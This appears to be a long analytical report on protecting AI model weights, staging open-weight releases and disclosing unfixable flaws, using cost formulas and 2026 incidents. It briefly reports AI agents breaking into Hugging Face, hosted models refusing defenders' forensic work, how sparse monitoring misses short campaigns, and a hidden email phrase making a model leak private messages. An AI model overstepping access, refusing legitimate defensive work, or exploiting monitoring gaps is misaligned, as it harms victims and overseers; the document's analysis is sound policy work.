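After a permanent breach, the harm continues but usually shrinks in importance, for two reasons. People give less weight to harm in the distant future, at a discount rate *r*, and the stolen thing loses value at a rate *v*. Harm that occurs *t* years from now therefore counts as *He*^(−(*r* + *v*)*t*) a year, and adding up all the years to come gives

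*H* / (*r* + *v*).

If the combined rate is 0.5, the same $10 million a year adds up to $20 million, ten times the cost of the repairable breach. The combined rate would be about 0.5 if, for example, the discount rate were 5% and the stolen model lost half its value every 18 months.

The answer depends heavily on *v*. A stolen fingerprint loses no value, so only the discount rate reduces future losses, and the cost rises to $200 million. If forgers' tools improve so fast that the fingerprint gains more than 5% in value a year, the total grows without limit, and the calculation has to stop at some date, such as the end of the owner's life. The danger from stolen model weights may fade more slowly than their commercial value, in which case a developer that uses the commercial rate will underestimate the harm.

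In the formula for a repairable breach, *T* starts at the theft rather than at its discovery. If the $2 million breach goes unnoticed for a year before the five weeks of repair, it costs $12 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes a case from April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so nearly all of *T* was the time before Anthropic noticed.

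### How the risk builds up

A small yearly risk becomes a large one if it continues. If the probability of a breach is 5% a year and each year is independent, the probability of at least one breach in *n* years is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 23% over five years and 40% over ten. If five developers each face the same risk with comparable models, the probability that at least one of them loses its weights within five years is 72%.

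Repairable breaches build up too, but after each one the owner can restore the safeguard, which is impossible after a permanent breach. Over five years, the expected loss is 23% of $20 million, or about $4.5 million, for the permanent breach and about $0.45 million for the repairable one. This estimate is based on a theft in the fifth year costing as much as one in the first, which is roughly right for a developer that keeps replacing its best model with a better one.

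Nobody knows the yearly probability of a theft. A short record without publicly confirmed thefts is consistent with a risk of either 1% or 10%, especially since some thefts may go unnoticed.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

Even a company that faces a large expected loss should not spend the whole amount on preventing it. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much it should spend. Let *p* be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, *L* the loss if a breach happens, and *S*(*z*) the probability that remains after it spends *z*. The company's net gain is

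(*p* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*,

and it should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that security spending has diminishing returns. For two broad families of *S*, they proved that the best amount is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *pL*.

A simple case shows where 1/*e* comes from. Suppose that *S*(*z*) = *pe*^(−*kz*), so that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best amount to spend is then *z* = ln(*kpL*)/*k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kpL*, which is never greater than 1/*e*. The share is highest when security spending is moderately effective, because a little very effective spending removes most of the risk, while very ineffective spending soon stops being worth the money.

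The table applies this to the two breaches, assuming each million dollars spent removes 63% of the remaining risk (*k* = 1 when *z* is in millions). The last row adds $180 million of harm to people outside the company.

| Breach | Loss if it happens | Expected loss over five years | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable | $2 million | $0.45 million | Nothing | 23% |
| Permanent | $20 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | 5% |
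| Permanent, with harm to outsiders | $200 million | $45 million | $3.8 million | 0.5% |

The first dollar spent on preventing the repairable breach saves only 45 cents, so the company should put its money into noticing and repairing breaches faster. It should spend $1.5 million on preventing the permanent breach, a third of the expected loss, although the yearly harm and the probability of a breach are the same. In the last row, the best amount to spend rises to $3.8 million but is only 8% of the expected loss, so a company that treated 37% as a target would spend far too much.

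### Where the limit breaks down

Gordon and Loeb were right to leave catastrophic losses out of their model, because they assumed that a company cares only about average losses. Under that assumption, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $100 million, but a company worth $1 billion would survive only the smaller loss. Such a company also cannot pay for more harm than it is worth. If its stolen AI model did $50 billion of damage, the owners would lose $1 billion and other people would bear the rest, so a developer that counts only its own losses will ignore most of the harm in the worst outcomes.

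Harm to outsiders causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In the table, the developer would spend $1.5 million when $3.8 million would be best for everyone, leaving the risk ten times as high. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to such cases and found that the 37% limit still holds when applied to everyone's combined losses. Getting a company to count losses it does not pay for usually takes regulation or legal liability.

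Another weakness is the assumption of diminishing returns. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but in which the company should spend up to half of its expected loss. With slightly looser conditions, the share can approach 100%. This happens when security spending achieves little until it reaches a threshold. A fence around three sides of a building hardly slows a burglar, so the fourth side adds almost all of the fence's value. Protection against a capable spy agency may well work the same way, because the agency can look for any route the developer has left open.

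### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights grades a developer's protection from SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker the protection could probably stop. Each level corresponds to an attack of a certain size.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
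| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading spy agency on a routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top spy agency on one of its highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is larger than the modest difference in money suggests, because a government also has things that a gang can hardly buy, such as legal protection for its hackers, access to communication networks and trained spies who can take a job at the company. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. A developer that blocks a spy agency from using 37 of them may still be at SL3, which is why the step to SL4 has the threshold that makes the 37% limit fail.

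In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to achieve it. A developer of an ordinary chatbot has no reason to aim for SL5. The right level of security depends on how much harm the stolen model could do and who would want it, and a developer can protect its most dangerous model more strongly than the rest.

### How well the leading developers protect their weights

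On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes that level as enough for routine cyberattacks but not for advanced espionage by a country such as China. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the level applies to the companies rather than to any particular model, so it does not show whether either company guards its best model more closely.

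Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both companies protect themselves, was blunter, telling the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Faisal adds that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's story.

Anthropic's objection is fair with regard to the exact level. Outsiders cannot see most of the company's controls or mistakes, so the true level could be higher or lower. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the main finding. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and governments that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no leading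 developer, itself included, can stop such attackers yet. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop some insiders, so Anthropic's own description roughly fits "at or just below SL3".

Both accounts leave the same gap, which is theft by a government. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policy, that the company recommends the industry aim for SL4 and for protection against every insider up to the chief executive. He approves of the recommendation, which is separate from Anthropic's own commitments.

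The gap may be hard to close because the attackers' position is improving. Anthropic gives several reasons in its August report, as summarised by ai.rud.is. It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some less secure than others, which gives thieves more places to try. Better AI models also help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. And as developers make distillation or fraudulent accounts harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The 5% yearly risk in the calculation above would then rise over time, and the security budget would need to rise with it.

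Outside suppliers add to the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that friendly hackers testing defences got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Although messages are not weights, they can contain training techniques, hastily pasted passwords, and the names of people with access to the weights.

### Why detection still pays

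Detection is still worth paying for even if nobody can repair a theft of weights, because it can stop a theft that is under way and reduce the harm after one that has succeeded. However, the usual case for detection is that it shortens *T*, which no longer appears in the formula. That is a reason to move some money from recovery to prevention.

A thief needs time to copy a very large file. Anthropic includes limits on outgoing traffic among its protections. In a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such documents, it describes these limits as a way to turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. If the developer's security staff have a one-in-five chance of noticing the theft on any given day, a thief who can finish in a day succeeds 80% of the time. One who needs 11 days, as in the earlier example of a terabyte leaving at one megabyte a second, succeeds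 only 9% of the time. The traffic limit and the monitoring would each achieve much less without the other.

After a successful theft, the developer can warn the people who have to defend against the stolen model. Suppose outside defences can halve the harm from the permanent breach that costs $20 million, starting the day they are in place. If the developer notices the theft at once, the total falls to $10 million. If it notices after a year, the total is about $13.9 million, because most of the worst harm has already happened. Noticing a year earlier therefore saves $3.9 million, more than the best prevention budget in either example with a permanent breach. Detection also lets the developer remove an intruder who would otherwise stay in its systems and steal the next model too.

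Detection fails in ways that are easy to overlook. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's filters against dangerous biology were switched off for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. <br>

The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so the fault went unnoticed for eleven months. In that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. The repair was simple, and a weekly test that sent a forbidden question through each channel would probably have found the fault within days.

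Partial monitoring also works better against long campaigns than short ones. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checks only 0.2% of one kind of internal traffic between its staff's software and its models. If the monitor flagged every bad exchange it checked, it would have an 86% chance of catching a campaign of 1,000 exchanges, but only a 2% chance of catching one of ten. Sampling is therefore reasonable against long campaigns, but a developer should record and check every attempt to access the weights, because a single successful attempt cannot be undone.

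### What stronger security costs

Some inexpensive protections greatly reduce the risk of a breach. Suppose that 1,000 employees can copy the weights, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of taking a bribe or falling for a trick. There is then a 63% chance each year that at least one will do so. Limiting access to 100 employees reduces that to just under 10%. If copying the weights also requires approval from two of those 100 people, a thief has to bribe or trick two of them, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. The real figure would be higher, since a trick that fools one employee may fool a colleague, and a hacker may find a way around the approval system. Even so, Anthropic's requirement that two people approve access to weights probably makes theft much less likely while causing little inconvenience.

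Other protections are expensive mainly because they slow people down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can reach. Researchers on an isolated network cannot freely install software or use outside services, and they have to wait for approvals. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on research and such rules waste 2% of it, the rules cost $100 million a year on top of the guards and equipment. That cost is easy to miss in a security budget.

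Restricting access also hurts safety work. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and outside experts who could find a dangerous flaw may be the first to lose access. A developer can reduce this harm by letting them run experiments on its machines without copying the weights. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Such rules can also keep a safety researcher from learning about a problem elsewhere in the company.

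A developer that accepts all these costs alone may fall behind less careful competitors. This is the best argument for a common requirement. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, supports one, and told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should have to. Rosen wants the government to contribute too, by sharing classified threat assessments and its own security expertise. That would cost the government little, and developers cannot buy it elsewhere. The competitive argument has limits, though, because theft also helps competitors. A company that saves $100 million on security and then loses its best model to a rival has lost more money than it saved.

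Money spent on guarding weights is also unavailable for other safeguards, and the best use of the next million dollars depends on how far the developer is ahead of freely available models. In the earlier example, a theft does $200 million of harm in all. If another $1 million of security halves one developer's yearly risk from 5% to 2.5%, it saves an expected $5 million a year. Suppose the same $1 million spent on repairing hospital software would instead cut the harm from any stolen model by 10%. With five developers at 5% each, the chance that at least one loses a model in a given year is 23%, so the repairs save about $4.5 million, nearly as much. If someone is certain to publish an equally dangerous open-weight model within the year, the repairs save $20 million, while guarding the weights saves much less because criminals can download the other model. A developer whose model is far more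 dangerous than anything freely available should therefore spend first on preventing theft, and one whose lead is about to disappear should spend more on helping people defend themselves against such models.

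## When should a release that cannot be undone be delayed or staged?

Developers also publish model weights on purpose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model later, but nobody can reverse the publication. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers therefore keeps the choice of whether to publish it. The value of that choice is called its *option value*, and economists have known how to calculate it since 1974.

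### The value of keeping a choice open

The idea comes from disputes about land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the economist Claude Henry, considered decisions such as whether to build on a tract of wild land. An owner who builds cannot get the wild land back, but one who waits can still build next year and may by then know more about what the land is worth wild or built on.

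The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a developer is planning for two years. An open release brings society benefits worth 10 a year, while hosting brings only 6, because fewer people can study or adapt the model. There is a 30% chance that the model, once open, will cause harm equal to 20 in the second year. If the developer hosts the model for the first year, it will know by the end of that year whether an open release would cause that harm.

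| Plan | First year | Second year if harmless (70%) | Second year if harmful (30%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −10 | 14 |
| Host in both years | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Host, then decide with full knowledge | 6 | 10 | 6 | 14.8 |
| Release now, if recall were possible | 10 | 10 | 6 | 18.8 |

The best available plan is to host the model for a year and then decide. This gives up 4 in the first year, but if the model turns out to be harmful, the developer ends the second year with 6 instead of −10. The last row is hypothetical, since nobody can recall published weights. If the developer could, releasing now would be worth 18.8 instead of 14, so being unable to recall the weights lowers the value of releasing now by 4.8.

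The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns. If it learned nothing in the first year, it would face the same risk at the start of the second. Releasing then would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average, while hosting would be worth 6, so it would keep hosting, for a total of 12. Releasing now would be better, because it is worth 14.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula for option value. If *B*ₒ and *B*ₕ are the second-year benefits of an open and a hosted model, it is

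E[max(*B*ₒ, *B*ₕ)] − max(E[*B*ₒ], E[*B*ₕ]),

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The first part is what the developer expects if it chooses after learning the truth, which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The second is what it expects if it has to choose on averages, which is 6. The option value is the difference, 2.8. It can never be negative, because someone with more knowledge can always ignore it.

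Releasing now can be the right choice even when the option value of waiting is positive. Without learning, releasing now is better than hosting by 2, so an option value of 2.8 leaves waiting ahead by 0.8. If the chance of harm were below 25%, releasing at once would be best even with perfect learning to come. If it were above 40%, hosting would be better even without learning. Between those figures, a developer that overlooks the chance to learn will release when it should have waited. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, which then have to be weighed against its costs as usual.

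Companies may already update their ordinary products quickly when they can reverse a change and slowly when they can't. That would produce the pattern of AI releases modeled in *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025), in which long quiet periods are followed by bursts of small patches and, more rarely, by big changes that are harder to reverse. Other motives could produce the same pattern.

### What there is to learn

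Hosting a model for a year will not reveal the whole truth about it. Suppose that the developer's tests catch a harmful model with probability *s*, never raise a false alarm, and lead to release if they find nothing. Waiting is then worth

10 + 4.8*s*,

which is more than 14 only if *s* is above five-sixths. Tests that catch four harmful models in five give 13.84, slightly less than releasing at once.

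Poor tests weaken the case for a short delay, but they strengthen the case for a long one when the possible harm is large enough. If the possible harm were 100 instead of 20, releasing now would be worth −10, waiting for the same imperfect tests about 9, and hosting throughout 12.

Current tests are poor at showing that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

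Some facts also emerge only after a release, such as what thousands of strangers will do with the weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) warns that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only once someone has developed or released a model with dangerous abilities. The agency concluded at the time that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted, and recommended that the government keep watch and prepare to act.

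Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some action is stronger when acting is the only way to learn. In their example, a company has to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. A developer can likewise publish a smaller or older model and see what people do with it. The developer can learn a lot about users this way, but little about abilities that only the largest model has.

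The prospect of learning does not always favour caution, either. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that it favours caution in an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the table, but the result can reverse when people choose how much to do. In one of his examples, a saver must decide how much to spend before learning what return the savings will earn. Spending is irreversible. If better information is coming, each dollar saved becomes more useful, which is a reason to save more. But the saver can also worry less about the future, which is a reason to spend more today. In Epstein's model, better information increases saving if the saver's risk aversion is below a certain level and reduces it if risk aversion is higher.

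A developer that publishes a series of models is a little like the saver, because each release uses up some of the risk that society can bear. If the developer expects to learn soon how to protect hospitals from its models, it might reasonably publish more now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later found that the cautious result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails when people are unwilling to trade benefits in one year for benefits in another.

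### What waiting costs

In the example, society loses 4 for each year the model is hosted instead of openly released. Part of that loss falls on researchers who need the weights. Researchers who can use a hosted model may see it change or disappear before anyone can repeat their experiments. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders with the weights can check a developer's safety claims and attack the model with the same tools criminals would use.

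Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that, besides gaining privacy, people who run a model on their own machines can keep the same version for as long as they like and don't depend on an outside company. But large models are expensive to run. *Beyond Release* estimates that the chips needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model at full precision cost at least $300,000 in early 2025. Most people who want independence have to use a smaller model or rent machines from a cloud company.

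Independence from a model's provider looks more valuable after the events of 2026. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers lost the model for nearly three weeks, while anyone with a downloaded model could have carried on working. Because nobody can recall published weights, a hospital that has them is guaranteed continued access, but it is also dangerous for criminals to have them.

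In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's defenders had to make sense of about 17,600 actions the agents had taken. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the defenders first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safeguards. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

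A hosted service could have met the need if it had already approved Hugging Face as a trusted defender. Anthropic had such an arrangement for Mythos 5, but only for a small group of partners, and the victim of an attack may have no time to apply. The case does not show how often defenders have this problem. One response is for hosts to approve many more defenders in advance, but until they do, an open model is a useful backup.

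Delaying a release can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that benefits as well as costs may be irreversible. If hospitals could have used an open model to find a flaw in their software before criminals did, releasing the model a year later will not undo the theft of their records. In the example, immediate release is the better plan if the permanent loss during the year of hosting is more than 0.8.

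Waiting helps even less if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose the rival does so at the start of the second year, and any harm then happens whatever the first developer does. Waiting is then worth 10 and releasing at once is worth 14, because the delay prevents no harm. If the developer is unsure whether the rival will publish, waiting is better only if the chance is below one in six. A developer has an obvious incentive to overestimate that chance.

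### Who is delayed?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which people a delay actually slows down. A spy agency that cannot download a model may steal it, distil it or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains free software has few such routes. If λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes, the share of the group that has one after *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

In Commey's illustrative example, well-equipped attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of withholding, 61% of the attackers but only 50% of the defenders have one, so the delay has held back the defenders more.

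Commey cautions that this does not settle the matter. Casual criminals have even fewer substitutes than defenders, so an open release gives them almost all of the new ability. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, permanent hosting in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent hosting rose to 32.3%, almost level with open release with safeguards at 33.4%. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how fast defenders can find a substitute, than for choosing a policy.

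### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that decides to wait may find that another has not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone has to live with the result. Suppose that ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

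1 − 0.9¹⁰,

or about 65%. None of the ten has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. One developer's restraint hardly helps, because if it promises never to publish, the other nine still bring the probability to 61%.

Two of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest are for developers to share their evidence and reasoning, and for each to allow for the unilateralist's curse privately. Sharing may be impossible if the evidence is itself dangerous. To allow for the curse, a developer inclined to publish should consider that, if its decision makes the difference, everyone else has probably looked at a similar model and decided against publishing. In one version of their calculation, an actor on its own should act whenever it estimates the benefit to be above zero, but one of four such actors should act only if its estimate exceeds the typical size of its own errors.

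The remaining remedy is to let the group decide. If publication required six votes out of ten, the same independent mistakes would lead to a wrong release only about once in 7,000 cases. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. They resumed under common guidelines after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California.

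The calculation does not fit AI developers perfectly. They rely on similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. That brings the probability of a wrong release closer to 10%, but it also makes voting less useful, because the voters would be wrong together. Some developers would also consider their profits when voting. For example, a company that sells access to a closed model gains when a free competitor stays off the market.

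Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes of such dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote could include the people whom the decision affects. For open weights, that would mean asking hospitals, researchers and software maintainers as well as AI companies.

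### GPT-2

The best-known attempt to stage a release was OpenAI's with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only a version with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

Between these steps, OpenAI and several universities studied how convincing people found the model's writing, whether extremists could fine-tune it, and how well software could recognise its text. By November, a detector was catching about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But in August, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, so for the last three months OpenAI was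 withholding a model that people could get elsewhere.

GPT-2 did not cause the surge in fake news that people had feared. Some concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and others that the delay had given everyone time to prepare. Nobody can tell which group was right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February. But the episode does show that a developer can collect useful evidence within nine months if it has planned the studies beforehand.

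OpenAI published the weights at every step, so no step could be undone, but the early releases put little at risk. These smaller models let OpenAI test the effects of release before it published larger ones.

### What each step should teach

Developers today usually stage a release by widening access to one model instead of publishing larger and larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three levels of hosted access between in-house use and open weights: an app, a programming interface and hosted fine-tuning. NTIA explains that waiting weeks, months or years before moving to the next level allows time for safety research and for the risks of the current level to appear. The delay is useful only if developers learn something at each level that matters for the next.

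| Step | What the developer should find out | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests inside the company | What the model can do without its safeguards | The developer |
| Hosted access | What people try to do with it, and how quickly the host can block misuse | The developer or a government, within hours |
| Weights for vetted users | Whether outside experts confirm the tests, and whether defenders have made their repairs | The developer can refuse new copies but has only contracts to control old ones |
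| Open weights | How people alter the model, which may guide later releases | Nobody |

Hosted access provides the most evidence at the least risk, because the host sees every request and can still withdraw the model. Blocked requests also show how many people want to misuse the model and could do so if the weights were open. But if a developer watches 1,000 users and sees no serious misuse, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of such users would misuse the model. That could still mean 3,000 of every million people who download the weights. The real number could be higher, since people who plan a crime tend to avoid a service that keeps logs.

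Giving a model's weights to vetted users risks making them public. Meta shared LLaMA's weights this way in 2023, and within days they were on a public message board. A developer should share weights with vetted users only if it could tolerate a leak. Otherwise, it should keep the weights on its own machines and let those users work with the model there.

Early access can give defenders a head start, but only if they use it in time. Commey calculates the chance that they do. If defenders put their protection in place at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the open release comes after τ years, the defenders are ready before both with probability

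μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, the defenders have a 70% chance of finishing first within a one-year window. If the defenders need two years and the attackers three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited window would barely raise it. A developer should therefore check how many hospitals have installed the repairs, as well as whether the agreed year is over.

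Somebody must also be able to stop the release before the last step. Inside a company, that should be a person whose success does not depend on the launch. Outside reviewers can help, but if each has a veto, one mistaken objection can block a good release, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If ten reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block 65% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A majority vote, or a single body that must publish its reasons by a fixed date, avoids this problem.

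Ordering a pause should require less evidence than approving a release, because a pause can end. In the two-year example, wrongly holding back a harmless model for a month loses about a third of a unit, whereas releasing a harmful one instead of hosting it loses 16 units. The US government's order against Fable 5 may have been a mistake, but officials could lift it after 18 days.

### Testing for the worst case

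A hosted trial shows how a model behaves with its safeguards on, so a developer also needs a worst-case test without them before it publishes the weights. OpenAI ran one before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger version to answer dangerous questions, trained it on difficult biology tasks with access to a web browser, and trained it separately on hacking contests. They then compared the retrained versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other companies' open models.

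*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one set of biology questions about practical know-how and fixing failed experiments. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological abilities already available in open models, and released it.

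This was a much better test than asking whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and it was far less burdensome than a year's delay. It had two weaknesses. The company that wanted to publish the model also ran the test and judged the result, although it asked outside experts to review the work. The test also measured only what attackers could do with the methods available in 2025, and a developer should leave a margin for methods that do not exist yet.

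A worst-case test also needs a clear idea of the attacker. A model that adds nothing to the abilities of a government laboratory might greatly help a biology student with $5,000. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that developers describe the attacker in advance by six attributes:

- technical skill
- knowledge of the subject, such as virology
- organisation, from one person to a large group
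- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- the time available

A developer that has to name the kinds of attacker it will consider before testing cannot test ten kinds and report only the one the model failed to help. Medical researchers similarly register how they will analyse a trial before they see the data, which stops them from later choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want. The attacker profile also shows later readers which attackers nobody considered.

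### Rules for tiers

Several proposals would turn such evidence into rules about who may have which model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. It notes that there is no common standard, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A voluntary rule would leave this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in place because any one developer could still release a model that the others would withhold.

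Toh and Jain propose sorting models into three tiers. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights. Models for research and development would be available on terms that get stricter as the models get more capable. The most capable models would stay on servers, where only approved organisations could use them. Assessors would rate each model on its abilities, its independence from human control, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of these ratings would set the tier. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes, not developers, would define the tiers.

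In their scheme, a model whose safeguards do not survive fine-tuning gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. If applied strictly, this rule would apply to every capable open-weight model, since nobody has yet built a safeguard that survives determined fine-tuning. The decision would therefore rest in practice on the model's knowledge and capabilities, and a developer that wanted to release the weights would have to limit those, for instance by filtering the training data.

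Z.ai, which publishes leading open-weight models, helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues. Under the framework, developers should set lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because a host's controls can reduce some of the risk. They should also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Society's ability to withstand harm can improve while the model stays the same. A model that is too dangerous to publish while hospitals are repairing their software may be acceptable once they have finished, so a decision not to release should come with a date to review it.

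## When should a weakness that cannot be fixed be disclosed?

Someone who finds a flaw in a safeguard can delay publishing it but cannot take it back once it is public. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights is in the same position. For ordinary software, security researchers mostly use *coordinated disclosure*, reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after an agreed time for repair, but this works well only if somebody can repair the flaw.

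### How coordinated disclosure works

The process usually has five steps:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions of the software have it.
2. The finder tells the software's maintainer privately and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
3. The maintainer writes and tests a repair while both sides keep quiet, a period known as the *embargo*.
4. The maintainer releases the repair with a public notice, so that users know to install it.
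5. The finder publishes the details, sometimes after a further delay.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) broadly follows this pattern for flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, because a maintainer without one may never fix the flaw. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline, but it may publish without the maintainer's consent if attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer does not respond.

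A flaw that affects several companies needs a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges repairs with all the affected companies and then publishes a notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that with a coordinator, no single company can suppress a finding for ever.

The embargo is useful because users can get a repair before most attackers learn of the flaw. Even for ordinary software, though, the repair may not be good enough. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair software with flaws that were not yet public. In 524 tests made after the agents had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded 92 times (18%). Some of those tests took place before the agents had finished their work, so 18% is not the failure rate for finished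 repairs, but it is a good reason to attack a repair again before announcing it.

When a weakness cannot be repaired, or a repair cannot reach every copy, as with downloaded AI models, an embargo has no natural end. Whoever found the weakness must either keep it secret indefinitely or publish it while people are still exposed.

Whether to disclose a flaw depends partly on whom it hurts. If a hidden phrase in an email can make an open-weight model forward its user's private messages, a company that runs the model would want to know, since it could filter its emails or switch to another model. If the flaw instead helps the person running the model plan a crime, that person has no wish to fix it, and it is the possible victims who need the warning.

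### Will someone else find it?

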